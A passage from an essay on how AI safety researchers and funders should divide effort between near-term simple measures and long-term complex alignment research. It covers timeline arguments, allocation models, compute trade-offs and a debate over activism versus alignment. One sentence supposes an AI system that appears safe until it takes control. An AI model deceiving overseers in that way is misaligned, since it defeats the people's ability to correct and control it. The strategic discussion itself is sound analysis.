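- Self-improvement: somebody who learns a skill early has longer to use it.
- Growth: an hour spent on recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work by other people later.
- Serial depth: research that needs a lot of serial time has to begin early.

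He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew covered at most a couple of years. He thought that research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while recruiting people or finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much now. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the next decade, and doing most of the research on particular risks after that.

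This advice depended on when AI would arrive. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he expected to have at least 25 years. The decade he was planning for ended in 2024, and the AI Futures Project now expects AI to outdo the best human researchers in 2027. A recruit who needs five years of training may start too late to help. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now that researchers can experiment on models much closer to the ones they worry about. By Ord's reasoning, more of the effort should now go into direct work.

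### Extra weight for near deadlines

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how to divide effort between preparing for AI arriving within 20 years and AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone he knew of thought AI was much more likely to arrive in the later period, but he suspected people were doing too little to prepare for the earlier one.

His argument starts from diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so each doubling helps about equally, whether from 100 to 200 researcher-years or from 1,000 to 2,000. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so an extra year of work counts for more. Only people working now can do that work, whereas future researchers can also help if AI comes later.

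For an extra unit of work on the "soon" problem (S) and the "later" problem (L), the ratio of their values is:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra year of work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as a year aimed at later AI, although his colleagues thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

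He also tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work in future. If adding 1% to all the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher permanently, the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median ratio between those amounts was 3. Multiplying it by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work for the later period was worth about 1.5 times as much as work for the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two assumptions.

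The estimates varied too much to settle the matter. Multiplying the lowest figures for each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. But the probabilities have changed a great deal since 2015. In the base case, dangerous AI has a 63% chance of arriving within three years. Early arrival is now more likely than late arrival, even though the early period is much shorter than the one Cotton-Barratt considered. Probability and diminishing returns therefore both favour preparing for early arrival.

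He also noticed a social problem. Somebody who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely early arrival will probably look foolish afterwards, which discourages people from doing it. If a large group does it and AI doesn't arrive early, the whole field may struggle to draw attention to the later danger. That risk has grown as more people talk publicly about 2027.

Similar reasoning applies to money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. It names the FTX Foundation among the organisations with a crucial role in reducing AI risk. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation collapsed in November 2022, so the later grants people were counting on never came.

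### A worked example

A small model with invented inputs illustrates how the best division of effort depends on the circumstances. Suppose a field can move its researchers freely between simple measures and a complex solution. An even split gives the base-case figures: the simple measures have strength s = 0.30, r is 10 years, d is 3 years, and the complex solution removes 95% of the risk if it comes first.

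Both kinds of work have diminishing returns: four times as many people make the simple measures only twice as strong, or the research only twice as fast. If a share c of the researchers work on the complex solution, the fraction of the risk that remains is:

(1 − s√(2(1 − c))) × (1 − 0.95 × d√(2c) / (r + d√(2c)))

The first bracket is the risk that remains after the simple measures, and the second is the risk that remains, on average, after the complex research. The next table gives the value of c that minimizes their product.

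| Case | d | s | r | Best share for complex research | Risk removed at best split | Risk removed at even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3 years | 0.30 | 10 years | 19% | 47% | 45% |
| AI arrives sooner | 1 year | 0.30 | 10 years | 3% | 43% | 36% |
| AI arrives later | 10 years | 0.30 | 10 years | 53% | 63% | 63% |
| Simple measures are stronger | 3 years | 0.50 | 10 years | 3% | 72% | 61% |
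| Simple measures are weaker | 3 years | 0.10 | 10 years | 78% | 31% | 30% |
| Alignment is easy | 3 years | 0.50 | 5 years | 8% | 74% | 68% |
| Alignment is hard | 3 years | 0.10 | 20 years | 55% | 21% | 21% |

The best share of effort ranges from 3% to 78%, and the strength of the simple measures affects it as much as the deadline does. If alignment is difficult, today's measures are weaker, which is a reason to look for something better, but the search also takes longer and is harder to rely on. With these numbers, the best split is then close to even.

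In most rows, though, an even split does nearly as well as the best one. The exceptions are cases where the deadline is very near or the simple measures are strong. In the base case, any reasonable mixture removes about 45% of the risk, compared with 42% if everyone works on simple measures and 28% if everyone works on the complex solution. Finding the exact best split therefore matters less than not putting everyone on the complex solution.

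If people think an average wait of one year and an average wait of ten are equally likely, the best share is 24%, slightly nearer to the best share for one year (3%) than for ten (53%). Serial time has a larger effect. If the research can't succeed in its first two years, the best share in the base case falls from 19% to 6%. Long research needs an early start, as Ord said, but if the deadline is close enough, even an early start may not help much.

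The best division of effort for a whole field also differs from the best choice for one person. Suppose only 5% of the field works on complex research in the base case. The next researcher would reduce the risk 2.2 times as much by joining them as by working on simple measures, even though four fifths of the field should work on simple measures. So someone can believe that simple measures deserve most of the effort and still have good reason to work on complex research.

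### How good does the complex solution have to be?

The example assumes that researchers want a solution that removes nearly all the risk. Paul Christiano argues for a different target in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He divides solutions into technical ones, which make AI systems safe, and social ones, which stop people from using unsafe systems. A stronger solution of one kind can make up for a weaker one of the other.

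Christiano measures a technical solution by its efficiency. If a safe system costs ten times as much as the best unsafe system that does the same task, its efficiency is 10%. An efficiency gap matters because resources invested in unsafe systems grow faster. Suppose safe investments grow at a continuous rate of 5% a year and 0.1% of the world's resources are in unsafe systems. If unsafe systems are 10% more productive, their share will hardly change in ten years, but if they are ten times as productive, investments in them will grow at 50% a year and reach about 8% of the total. Only a very strict worldwide agreement could prevent that, and Christiano doubts countries would manage one.

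He thinks society has a good chance of coping with a 10% efficiency gap but probably couldn't cope with a tenfold one. Most of the value therefore comes from raising the efficiency of safe AI from 10% to 90%. Going from 1% to 10% achieves less because the gap is still too large for laws and informal cooperation to handle, as does going from 90% to 100%, because society could probably have managed the remaining gap anyway.

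This connects simple and complex solutions more closely than the worked example does. Fairly weak measures, such as modest regulation or engineers' preference for working on safe projects, can be enough if the technical solution is good. Researchers can also aim for an imperfect solution, which may take less time. In the base case, a complex solution that takes five years on average and has a strength of about 0.58 is as valuable as one that takes ten years on average and has a strength of 0.95.

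Christiano's model assumes that a partly safe system diverts some resources while its users keep the rest. It doesn't fit a system that appears safe until it takes control, for which 90% might be no better than nothing. He also makes an exception for very fast AI development. If the first developer could overtake everyone within weeks and no rival was close behind, it might stay ahead even with a safe system that was only a tenth as efficient. In that scenario, which he considered unlikely, raising efficiency from 0.001% to 10% could matter most.

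### Who should give up computing power for safety?

Researchers inside an AI company compete for computing power as well as money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. His model is much the same as the one in his work on risk ceilings and covers the same 18 months of development. In the model, the company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how far development falls behind.

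If the computing power comes from customers, they get less service for a while, but AI develops on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows development, and halving that research's share delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but people also live longer with each dangerous model, and customers wait longer for better ones.

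Gan's main result is that the less harmful source of computing power depends on how much of capability research's share customers can use once that research ends. If they can use most of it, a delay hurts them a lot, so taking computing power from customers now does less harm. If they can't, a delay hurts them little, and capability research should contribute as well. The dividing line is the share of computing power that customers receive afterwards, which is 63.5% in his main scenario.

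The starting shares also matter. Once capability research uses more than about 64% of the total, a company loses less by taking computing power from it than from customers, whatever customers can do later. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of the company's spending on computing was for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the company should take the computing power from capability research.

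He also finds that the company should do more of the extra safety work early, because knowledge gained early protects against every later model. One plan takes computing power only from customers and uses more of it for safety at the start. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. The best plan he tested that also slows capability research reduces the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

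These results depend on strong assumptions, including a single company with no aims of its own, a regulator who can see how it uses every chip, and a danger that ends when development does. They also assume that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated computing power, and that additional computing power has diminishing returns for the rest. Nearly tripling the researchers' share of computing power, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore makes them learn only 36% faster. The estimate of their productivity is again based on judgment rather than measurement.

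Gan's main scenario also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, contrary to Ord's worry about nearsightedness. If half of what researchers learn from this year's models doesn't apply to next year's, spending early is less attractive. Gan treats safety research as a single activity that reduces risk a little at a time, so his results are more useful for deciding how much of it to do and when than for choosing between improving filters and studying agent foundations.

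### Aligning AI or slowing it down?

The same choice between simple and complex solutions came up in November 2026, when Herd and cousin_it debated whether people should spend more on alignment or on slowing AI down. They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were content to publish. Each persuaded the other on many points, whereas in an earlier debate they had continued to disagree.

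According to Barlark's summary, cousin_it thinks people undervalue activism for a slowdown and should move some money towards it. AI companies work much faster than society can respond. Outsiders can still make a technology safer, as the campaigner Ralph Nader did for cars without working on car technology. Herd replied that such broad arguments can't settle the matter because so much depends on the project. He built simple mathematical models and linked to a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates.

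A simple comparison shows how much the estimates matter. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment and that dangerous AI is three years away. One more researcher adds three years of work. A campaigner who delays AI by a single day adds 2.7 years, because each of the 1,000 researchers gets another day. Campaigning looks very attractive if one person can achieve that, but 1,000 equally successful campaigners would together have to delay AI by almost three years. Lifland estimates that even Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gains only two or three days.

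The two also discussed whether employees should resign in protest. One suggestion was that, ideally, fewer than 5% of alignment staff at AI companies would quit publicly, along with a larger share of capabilities staff. Herd worries that if everyone concerned leaves, only the optimists will remain. He also shares the concern that some alignment work hides warning signs.

They ended by recommending urgent work on both alignment and a slowdown, and on better models for choosing between them. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how to choose. cousin_it argues in general for shifting money towards activism, while Herd would judge each project separately.

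Herd's first priority, ahead of either option, is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, which he thinks people currently judge mostly by "vibes". Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) also lists risk evaluation as a separate requirement.

In the worked example, knowing the strength of the simple measures would help about as much as hiring a fifth more researchers. Suppose the strength is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50. Without knowing which, the field does best to put 19% of its researchers on the complex solution, which removes 47% of the risk on average. If it could find out first, it would put 78% on the complex solution when the strength is 0.10 and 3% when it is 0.50, removing 51% of the risk on average.

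### Three ways to choose

Some people conclude that nearly everyone should prepare for a short deadline. Google DeepMind's preference for measures that developers can add at any time is a moderate version of this view. The case for it is stronger if METR continues to find that AI is speeding up research, if governments make no progress towards an agreement, and if present safeguards keep working on more capable models in tests that the models can't recognise. It is weaker if pretraining loss returns to its old trend or if forecasters push their dates back again.

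A short deadline also changes which work is useful. The post *timing of existential risk mitigation* uses climate change as an example. If climate change does great harm within ten years, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than the gradual build-up of emissions, so people would need to prepare differently. For AI, preparing for 2027 means securing existing data centres and auditing models that resemble today's, while preparing for 2040 could include designing new kinds of AI.

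Others want to keep long programmes going in case there is time to finish them. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to be sure when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for collective efforts than for individual ones. A field can prepare for several dates at once, which one person usually can't. Long programmes are also hard to restart after their members have found other jobs, but a small team can preserve the knowledge and expand if there turns out to be more time.

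An enforceable agreement between the United States and China would be the clearest reason to expand long programmes. Another would be evidence that present safeguards stop working on stronger models, since improving those safeguards would then achieve less. A third would be AI that could reliably do conceptual research, because a few people could then finish work that now looks too long. If most long programmes turn out to need many steps that AI can't shorten, it is harder to justify more than a small investment in them while the deadline looks close.

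The third approach is to let people do what they are best at. Cotton-Barratt's figures offer some support for this, because he concluded that work for early and late AI had broadly similar value. If so, an unusually good opportunity in either area is often better than an average one in the other. Alexander lists very different needs for his two plans: a global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify a treaty, while the fallback needs careful companies with a large lead and strong alignment teams. Few people could contribute equally to all of these.

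*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) applies a similar argument to jobs at the leading companies. Critics say that improving the alignment of current models helps the companies release them sooner and won't work for superintelligence. Halberstadt thinks an independent researcher should consider this objection when choosing a topic, but that it isn't a reason to turn down a job. The companies have plenty of talented applicants, he argues, so somebody else would take the job, perhaps somebody who doesn't care about extinction. A concerned employee could choose research that might apply to superintelligence, and would have more influence by resigning later than by never joining. He recommends that people publicly state, before they start, what would make them leave.

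His argument depends on the replacement being just as good. If skilled alignment researchers are scarce, a refusal would slow the company down, which is what some of the critics want. Someone with a well-paid job at an AI company also has a personal reason to believe they can do the most good there.

Choosing projects by comparative advantage works best when people differ more in ability than the projects differ in value. A mathematician who is five times as productive in theory as in safety testing should probably stay with theory, unless the testing is more than five times as valuable. But people tend to be good at work that already exists, so if everyone chose this way, perhaps nobody would train treaty inspectors or design tests of whether today's results apply to superintelligence. Funders are better placed than individual researchers to notice such gaps, and they can pay people to learn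 the missing skills if there is enough time left for the training.
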